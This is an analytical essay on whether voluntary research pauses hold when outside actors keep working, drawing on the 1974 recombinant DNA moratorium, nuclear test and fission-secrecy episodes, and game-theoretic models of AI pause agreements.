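# Whether voluntary pauses on dual-use technology hold when outside actors stay unbound

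## What a voluntary pause is and who can stay outside it

In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and Western laboratories stopped doing them. The Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme based on the same techniques.

Since 1939, scientists, companies and governments have repeatedly tried pauses of this sort on nuclear fission results, nuclear tests, engineered viruses, the editing of human embryos and, in 2026, the most capable AI systems. In most of these cases, somebody who could do the work, or soon would be able to, had not agreed to stop. People now cite the old cases when they argue about AI, which has revived the question of whether a pause can hold under that condition and whether it does any good if it holds. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language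 Models* (2023), for instance, likens the 1974 moratorium to proposals then being made for generative AI.

### Terms

A voluntary pause, or moratorium, is an agreement or decision to stop some research or development for a time when no law or treaty requires it. For example, the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. The first type put antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacteria that lacked them, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Laboratories could ignore the letter without breaking any rule. The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to keep such molecules from spreading.

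An insider is an actor that has agreed to the pause. An outsider is an actor that has not agreed to it and could do the paused work or is trying to become able to. One country can contain both. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the Soviet Union was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA when it sent three scientists to the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists worked out what should follow the pause.

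A pause is unilateral if one actor stops without waiting for others. The United States came close to a pure example in November 1969, when it ended its offensive biological weapons programme with no treaty in place, though it meant that halt to be permanent (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). A conditional pause begins only if others join, or ends if they do not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets out one for the two leading AI powers, in which each side declares its computing power and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. It argues that a country that restrains itself alone is left exposed, that both gain if both stop, and that the deal lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The next section covers the game theory behind this argument.

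In American and European export rules, "dual-use" refers to goods with both civil and military uses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also gives a wider sense, which covers technologies that serve beneficial and harmful ends generally and is more useful for discussing pauses. Gene splicing, for example, led to human insulin and new vaccines as well as to weapons research. An outsider who continues dual-use work may therefore have a good reason, or at least a plausible cover story.

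### What actually stops

People who call for a pause can leave it vague what is to stop, and a good deal turns on the answer.

The 1974 signers wanted two types of experiment deferred and left the rest of the field open. For splicing animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for care. Insiders give up little under such a narrow pause, but the surrounding work continues, and people may learn from it how to do the deferred part. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models would have a similar problem, because researchers could still find methods that get more out of the same amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts some research for this reason. It would also ban work on more efficient chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

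In a publication pause, researchers continue their experiments but stop publishing the results. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that it would not reach Germany, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The United States did roughly the reverse after 1969. It had given up its biological weapons, but its Defense Department published technical details of the bomblets for delivering them as late as 1972, and Leitenberg reports that the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied them.

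A funding pause applies only to researchers who take the funder's money. In October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop funding new experiments that might make the viruses behind influenza, SARS and MERS more virulent or contagious. The effect varied even among researchers the government already funded. HHS, the US health department, explained that work under contract had stopped, while work under existing grants was subject to a voluntary pause. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* pointed out that some of the best-known research of this kind, including a Dutch team's creation of a dangerous H5N1 bird flu strain, took place outside the country.

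A country that stops testing weapons keeps its warheads and designers, and usually its test site. France needed little more than a political decision to resume nuclear testing after a three-year pause. President Chirac announced a series of eight tests in June 1995, according to *Fifteenth anniversary*, a page from the CTBTO, the body that prepares for the global test ban treaty.

A halt on deployment is probably the easiest kind to check, since it is clear whether, for example, a reactor is running, but it does the least to keep know-how from spreading. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which followed the Fukushima accident in Japan. The moratorium was not voluntary for the operators, but it shows the limits of stopping use, because it did not immediately reduce what German engineers knew about reactors.

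### Outsiders and what moves them

A secret military programme has no public position on a pause, and may even belong to a government that endorses it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes several pressures behind the Soviet decision to build such a programme. Soviet officials distrusted the American halt of 1969, and former weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that American weapons work continued. Soviet biologists also lagged badly behind the West and wanted money to catch up, and the surest way to get it was to promise a weapon. A pledge by foreign scientists to be careful with bacteria could do little about the distrust or the need for money.

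Rival states that openly decline to join a pause are easier to understand because they explain their reasons. France exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were observing a moratorium on tests. Physics Today's *France goes nuclear* (2015) quotes President de Gaulle as saying of France, "Since this morning, she is stronger and prouder." Shut out by American secrecy, France had built the bomb independently, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) says proliferation became part of French national identity. France wanted prestige and independence, which a pause among the three powers that already had the bomb did not offer.

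Actors who are behind can also object that a pause is unfair because it keeps the leader ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, reports Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Those rivals can sincerely hold this view even if they share every worry about the technology.

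Firms can stay outside a pause because the people who called it neither fund nor regulate them. Firms are motivated by the prospect of a product and the fear that a competitor will develop it first. These motives do not always prevail. The safety guidelines that followed the 1974 pause bound institutions with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that private companies without such funding complied voluntarily. In 2014 the White House could only encourage researchers to stop, "whether federally funded or not", in wording reprinted in GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

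Researchers might also avoid a pause by moving to a country that has not joined it. The argument that they would rests mostly on analogy. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares permissive countries with tax havens, which survive because any one country profits from attracting capital, even though governments broadly agree that they would gain by closing them. Advanced AI would bring far larger gains, so the incentive to host researchers should be stronger. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes this, arguing that countries that flout international norms typically do not attract innovation. It adds that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one. If that is right, relocation is a weak threat to a pause early on, when the work needs a whole community of skilled people, but a serious one later, when a small group can follow a known method.

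### Three questions for each case

1. Did the insiders comply?
2. What did outsiders do meanwhile?
3. What ended or replaced the pause?

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research has an excellent record of compliance but looks terrible as a restraint on outsiders. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and describes it as "universally observed". But by Leitenberg's account, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, and the programme eventually comprised 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

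Both answers can be true because compliance is a fact about the people who agreed. They are the ones who found the danger convincing, or had least to lose by waiting. The actors with the strongest reasons to continue never enter the count. Nor does good behaviour among insiders slow anyone else, except where the outsider depends on the insiders' results. (The Soviet programme did lean on American work to some degree, which is why the 1972 publications matter.)

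How much an active outsider undermines a pause depends on the type of danger. The 1974 signers were worried about modified bacteria escaping from laboratories, and the organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda, as Cobb (2025) describes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Having fewer laboratories do risky splicing reduced the chance of an accident, whatever the Soviet army was doing.

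The third question matters for outsiders too, because a pause is often followed by rules that bind people who never agreed to it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the one of 1974 and the American funding pause of 2014, from those that became lasting law, such as the bans on human cloning. Initial intentions are a poor guide to how a pause will end. Germany's nuclear moratorium was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Even a lifted pause can leave rules behind, as the NIH guidelines show.

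### Why the record is hard to read

Voluntary pauses are uncommon, and researchers have studied few of them closely. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from a project on technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but held back from. At the time, the project had recently finished studies of three, namely geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Even a government's public pause can be poorly documented. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases sent letters about the 2014 moratorium to at least 14 institutions, yet the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* calls the moratorium's extent and impact unclear.

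High compliance can also mean that a pause required very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements, with hardly any enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement is not very important. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the finding but rejected the inference. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both counts are about equally low, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

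States also choose agreements that are easy to keep. An observer needs to know an agreement's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Deeper agreements need stronger threats of punishment to hold. In the paper's example of two countries cutting tariffs, threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to secure a cut of 5 percent, but even threatening a permanent return cannot secure a cut much above 37 percent.

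The depth of a pause is the amount of work that insiders would have done without it, which can be zero. Cobb records that in a 1983 lecture Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, called fears of human cloning unjustified because the technique did not yet work even in mice. A moratorium on human cloning that year would have held because no one could yet clone a human. The 1974 pause was deeper, since Berg and colleagues wrote that several groups were already planning experiments with the new methods. But only about seven months passed between their letter and the Asilomar conference, and the scientists who paused expected to resume. Their restraint is weak evidence of what they would have done over ten years.

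Secret violations surface late. The first defector from the Soviet programme reached the West in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Anyone judging the 1974 pause in the early 1980s would have lacked the most important evidence on the second question. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet documents from the time of the decision were still classified in 2016.

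Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people also underestimate restraint, because weapons that nobody built leave little trace while broken arms treaties are remembered. He notes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, and he suspects that many other cases never reached the public record. This is a fair correction to more pessimistic histories, but for recent pauses, undiscovered violations seem the bigger worry. The Soviet expansion had been under way for more than seventeen years before its first defector emerged, and a pause that began in 2015 was only eleven years old in 2026.

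## When stopping makes sense while a rival continues

An actor deciding whether to stop has to guess what its rival will do. Game theorists model this choice with four outcomes: both stop, both continue, or either one stops alone. Whether a pause can hold depends on how each side ranks these outcomes, and a small change in the estimated danger can reverse the ranking.

### One table, two games

*Agreements Have a Clock* builds such a table for two countries developing advanced AI. Each country values its survival at 1 and control of the technology at a further 4. A country that continues alone gets the full 4, and if both stop or both continue, each gets half. Continuing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and stopping lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control, and its probability is 10 percent if both stop, 20 percent if one continues and 40 percent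 if both do. A country that continues alone can therefore expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. In each cell below, the first number is the country's expected payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Country continues | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival stops, a side gets 3.2 by continuing and 2.5 by stopping. If its rival continues, a side gets 1.0 by continuing and 0.6 by stopping. So both continue and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both stopped.

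Now suppose that one country racing alone is as dangerous as two, so the middle probability rises from 20 to 40 percent and nothing else changes.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Country continues | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country is now worse off continuing alone than if both stop, which makes this an assurance game. With these numbers, the switch happens when the danger from a lone racer passes 34 percent. Cheating is no longer worthwhile, even though neither country has become more trustworthy.

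Continuing is still the best reply to a rival that continues, so a country in the second table should stop only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to stop. But with the original risks, a country that valued control at less than 2 would do better to stop whatever its rival did.

More danger does not always help a pause hold, though. The paper's agreement depends on each side's threat to resume if it catches the other cheating. In the paper's own AI scenario, which uses different risks from those in the table, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and the leading country would rather keep waiting than resume. The rival then has no reason to fear being caught. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable.

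Some AI executives describe their position in a way that matches the second table. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." But saying this carries no penalty, and someone facing the first table would also have reason to say it.

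### Additive and weakest-link risk

The chance of catastrophe when one side continues alone did all the work in that example, and it depends on the type of danger.

If ten laboratories each have a 1 percent chance per year of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. If eight of them pause and two outsiders continue, it falls to 1 − 0.99^2, or 2.0 percent. Because each laboratory adds to the total risk, the outsiders reduce the benefit of the pause without cancelling it. This assumes that they do not take over the abandoned work. If each outsider ran five times as many experiments, at the same risk per experiment, the total would return to 9.6 percent.

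With a weakest-link risk, a single programme is enough to cause the harm. If one developer builds an AI system that nobody can control, for example, it matters little how many others held back. The pause only delays the harm, and has no effect on the timing if an outsider was already ahead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* describes a scenario in which the leading country stops for 12 months and spends them on safety research while a follower continues. The benefit of the pause depends heavily on whether the leader's eventual success also ends the danger from the follower, for example through some defensive intervention. If it does, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the pause lowers that chance only from 99 to 94 percent. These figures come from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts, but the contrast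 does not depend on their exact size.

Delay can still be worthwhile if someone uses the extra time. The 94 percent falls to 47 if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. But if the leader spends its year serving customers and does no dedicated safety research, the 80 percent falls only to 71, and the follower overtakes the leader.

The type of risk also affects the temptation to stay outside a pause. If the pause is additive, an outsider gets most of the safety that others provide while keeping its own programme, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Staying outside a weakest-link pause destroys that safety for everyone, including the outsider, so an outsider that believes in the danger has a selfish reason to join. However, one capable outsider that does not believe in the danger is enough to make the pause fail.

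### How long the delay lasts

Suppose the insiders are L months ahead and a share f of the outsider's progress is spillover from their work. While everyone is working, the outsider makes one month's progress each month. Once the insiders stop, the outsider loses the spillover and makes only 1 − f months' progress each month, so it catches up after L/(1 − f) months. With a lead of 7 months and a spillover share of one half, it catches up after 14 months. If restarting takes two months, the insiders have until month 12 to decide whether to restart.

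The formula assumes that spillover ends on the day the pause begins, which is doubtful because the outsider can keep studying papers and copying products that the insiders had already released. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes that spillover shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, since the outsider has less left to learn. In the notation used here, the outsider then catches up after L × −ln(1 − f)/f months. In the same example, that is 9.7 months, so the decision is due by month 7.7.

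| Spillover share | Months to draw level if spillover ends at once | Months if it fades with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| 80% | 35.0 | 14.1 |

*Lead of 7 months, before subtracting the time needed to restart.*

The two versions differ most when the outsider depends heavily on the insiders, which is exactly when a unilateral pause looks most attractive.

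Both versions also assume that the outsider's research speed stays constant. An outsider that sees an opening may spend more or hire people whom the pause has left idle. If it doubles its research speed, the 14 months become 7. Computing power may also grow in the meantime. The paper's calibration assumes that it doubles every six months. A follower that secretly breaks a joint pause then needs 12 months to catch up if it starts on the first day, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two, although the visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout.

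The insiders may also have misjudged their lead. If it is 4 months, the simple formula gives 8 months instead of 14, and they may learn this only when the outsider announces a result. Even if their estimate is right, setting the limit at the point where the outsider catches up is generous, because an insider that restarts then has no time left to deal with a surprise.

An insider can prolong the delay by slowing down instead of stopping. At constant speeds, an outsider never overtakes a leading insider that moves at least as fast as the outsider's own research. With a spillover share of one half, the insider can slow to half speed without being overtaken, though its lead still shrinks towards zero.

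Spillover is central to the case for an American slowdown in AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to train on and worse algorithms to steal. Whether f is large enough for that is an empirical question, which this report addresses later with the measured leads.

### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

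The delay formula takes the outsider's behaviour as given. In a race, each side also decides how careful to be, based partly on what it knows about the others.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

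Putting two teams, full enmity and μ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

- 0 percent if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability
- 42 percent if every team knows every team's capability

If a team doesn't know how skilled it or its rivals are, cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning but definitely increases the danger, and with these numbers it prefers to be careful. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When every team's skill is public, the leader cuts safety just enough to keep the runner-up from competing, which means cutting nearly all of it if the two are close. Ignorance is always safest in this model, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

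More competitors generally make the race worse. When teams have no information, going from two to five of them raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent. Halving the enmity between them lowers that chance to 20 percent.

Some behavioural evidence supports the idea that weaker teams take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game with volunteers is very different from a national programme, so these findings may not carry over.

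This is a problem for pauses, because inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped may also learn how far it had got. But Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with knowledge of capability, and knowing that a rival has stopped has a different effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms push a technology forward, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they never push the technology past a certain level in equilibrium, since a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which they race forever and disaster is certain. A good inspection regime would therefore show quickly whether a rival is still working while revealing as little as possible about its capability, though it is unclear whether inspections can separate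 the two.

Warnings have the same drawback. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that publishes evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. Such findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor can infer from the warning how far the laboratory has got, and may start its own next training run sooner. A laboratory that explains why it is pausing could set off the same reaction.

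### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a state would choose to pause work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

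Two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing means full safety (s = 1), while racing means s = 0.85, a 15 percent chance that the winner causes a catastrophe. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The figure is more a judgement about a range of opinions than a measurement.

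Four other quantities matter:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

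If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that has paused gives a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. Let Q be the probability that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice. The state then prefers to pause in the following cases:

- If the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

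For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (Δ = 0, Q = 0.5, W = 1 and σ = 0.1), B = 1.5. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, and pausing against a racing rival lowers it to 18 percent. The first formula gives 1.59 and the second 8.86, so a state that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good should join a mutual pause but not pause alone.

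The other rows below come from the same formulas.

| Case | C needed to pause if rival pauses | C needed to pause if rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal rivals, smaller advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Frontrunner, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any | 1.35 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

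Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race, as happens with the equal rivals in the top row when C is below 1.59. In Trust, which is the assurance game, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The same rivals are in this world when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is a mutual pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens in the last two rows if C is 2, because the frontrunner is confident enough to be careful and the laggard sees a chance to get ahead.

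These rows are relevant to the 2026 dispute over unilateral pauses. A clear frontrunner can rationally pause alone even when the harm from losing control is too small to stop two equals from racing. The pause would not lead the laggard to join.

Some features of the model are questionable. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and does so safely, so a "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, yet in the formulas somebody always wins. The safety level also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the thresholds for equal rivals become 2.93 and 5.16. A safer race thus makes pausing alone easier to justify, simply because the racer gains less speed.

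Roussel and colleagues also cite open letters, polls and new government institutes as evidence that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023. They are probably right, but the thresholds apply to that harm relative to the prize, and governments may also have come to value the prize more.

### Why coalitions stay small or shallow

With more than two actors, each can hope the others will stop instead. Economists have studied this problem closely in environmental treaties, which no country has to join.

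In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) uses a prisoner's dilemma with many countries, five in his main example. Each country gains 3 for every country that cooperates, itself included, and loses 4 if it cooperates. No country cooperates alone, because that would yield 3 − 4 = −1. Two countries that sign a treaty get 6 − 4 = 2 each, so they have a reason to keep to it. The three outsiders get 6 each without cooperating. A third country that joined would get 9 − 4 = 5, less than the 6 it already has. The treaty therefore stops at two members, although each country would get 11 if all five joined.

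Many countries may sign a treaty when there is little to gain from it. Barrett describes 150 countries, each of which gains 1 for every country that cooperates and loses 149 by cooperating itself. All 150 sign, because the treaty is worthless to the others if even one stays out, and each ends up with a net gain of 1. With the payoffs from the first example, full cooperation would give each of the 150 countries a net gain of 446, but only two would sign.

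In this version, Barrett assumes that signatories keep every promise, but the coalition stays small because it is hard to get countries to join. Even a deep agreement with perfect compliance can therefore leave most of the problem unaddressed.

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once a given number of countries have joined. In the five-country example, a clause requiring all five would give each country a choice between 11 if it signs and 0 if it doesn't. This works only if the other four would really rather get nothing than proceed without the missing member, or if they can bind themselves beforehand. Otherwise, if one country refuses, the other four could still get 12 − 4 = 8 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to drop the clause, and the holdout would collect 12. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires,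 and concludes that the clause usually helps countries coordinate but does little to deter free-riders.

A conditional pause between two powers holds only if both take part, and each can credibly threaten to resume if the other does. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain cooperation because neither wants to cooperate alone. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain once there is a third capable actor.

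Stopping can make more sense when outsiders face penalties. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, restricted trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits the threat of those sanctions with deterring free-riding. The protocol also had an easier task than most treaties because, by his account, the industrial countries would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did.

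Theory predicts small coalitions, but many treaties are large. *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* (Harstad) reports that the average international environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and that more than three quarters have over five. Many of these agreements may be shallow, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But the theory may also be too narrow. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular payoff formulas. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that a coalition can start small and grow large if its members cooperate only partially. It also finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and last long and broad ones that are shallow and soon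 end.

### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models have two players, each with a single will. Roussel and colleagues concede that governments also play domestic games, and that a president who faces an election every four years may not do what is best for the country over twenty years. The Soviet Union of the 1970s was hardly a single player on this subject either, since it had biologists at Asilomar while it ran a weapons programme at home. A foreign government that negotiates with one part of such a state may learn little about the other.

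The models also assume that each side knows what the other wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* states that its values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and real rivals have to guess each other's. No estimate of shared danger would have captured France's motives in 1960, for instance. A pause can also fail because one side doubts that the other will stop, even when the payoffs favour it. Under the payoffs in the second table above, a pause requires at least a two-thirds chance that the rival will stop. Soviet officials distrusted the American halt of 1969 and would probably have put the chance lower.

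Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms would have been willing to stop. If trust is moderate, an immediate stop and an endless race are both possible. Faster detection can then worsen outcomes before it improves them, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

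Secret programmes are the biggest problem for the simple tables, which assume that everyone can see who has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds inspections to the first table. A country that complies gets 2.5, while one that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and falls back to 1.0 if it is caught in time. A 32 percent chance of detection is therefore enough to make cheating no better than complying. That seems achievable, but a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The necessary inspections also become more expensive as growing computing power shortens the time in which catching a cheat is still useful. In the paper's main example, after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the pause is worth to either country, and the agreement can then collapse even if nobody has cheated.

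## 1939 to 1963: withheld fission results and the first nuclear test moratorium

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, worried about nuclear weapons for more than five years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he began to wonder whether some kind of atomic nucleus might release two neutrons when hit by one. Each of those could hit another nucleus, and the resulting chain reaction would release enormous energy. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and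 they suspected that he was after money.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei undergo fission, or split, when neutrons hit them. Fission could sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough new neutrons, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on that question secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

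### The request to Paris

The only other group then doing experiments like Columbia's was in Paris, under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February, explaining that he might send a cable in a few weeks asking for secrecy and was writing only so that Joliot-Curie would understand it. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not the need to keep them quiet. No cable came, and the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of secrecy. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

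The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review*. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

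Szilard and his friends then organised a scheme in about two weeks. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. The manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

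On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to the French. They replied that it was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's findings. Szilard answered that those findings concerned a harmless side effect. In his final cable, on about 6 April, Joliot-Curie said that he wanted to publish now. His group then sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

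Accounts of his reasons differ. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history published in 1945, attributes the refusal to a single letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who had access to Joliot-Curie's papers and interviewed one of his collaborators, found several motives:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
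- His group expected nuclear power much sooner than nuclear weapons, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
- They thought that papers circulating in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

A journalist's mistake probably strengthened the second motive. An American news release had wrongly presented the French discovery as a confirmation of the work in Washington, so the French had reason to think someone else was already getting the credit.

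### Why one refusal was enough

Once one capable group publishes a result, anyone can read it, so other laboratories protect nothing by withholding the same result, and they lose the credit for finding it. A single capable group can therefore defeat a publication pause, however many laboratories have agreed to it. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the physicists there published their papers.

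Szilard thought withholding could continue even though Joliot-Curie had not joined. When the first French paper appeared, nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, its physicists could read Joliot-Curie's results while Joliot-Curie could not read theirs, and that this disadvantage would eventually persuade him to join. The argument has some merit, since one-sided silence gives a holdout a selfish reason to join. But those who stay silent must wait for him without reward, and the French published the missing figure on 22 April.

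That paper prompted scientists in several countries to act. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Soviet physicists may have approached their Academy of Sciences for the same reason. Weart judges that Szilard's effort nearly succeeded, then failed disastrously.

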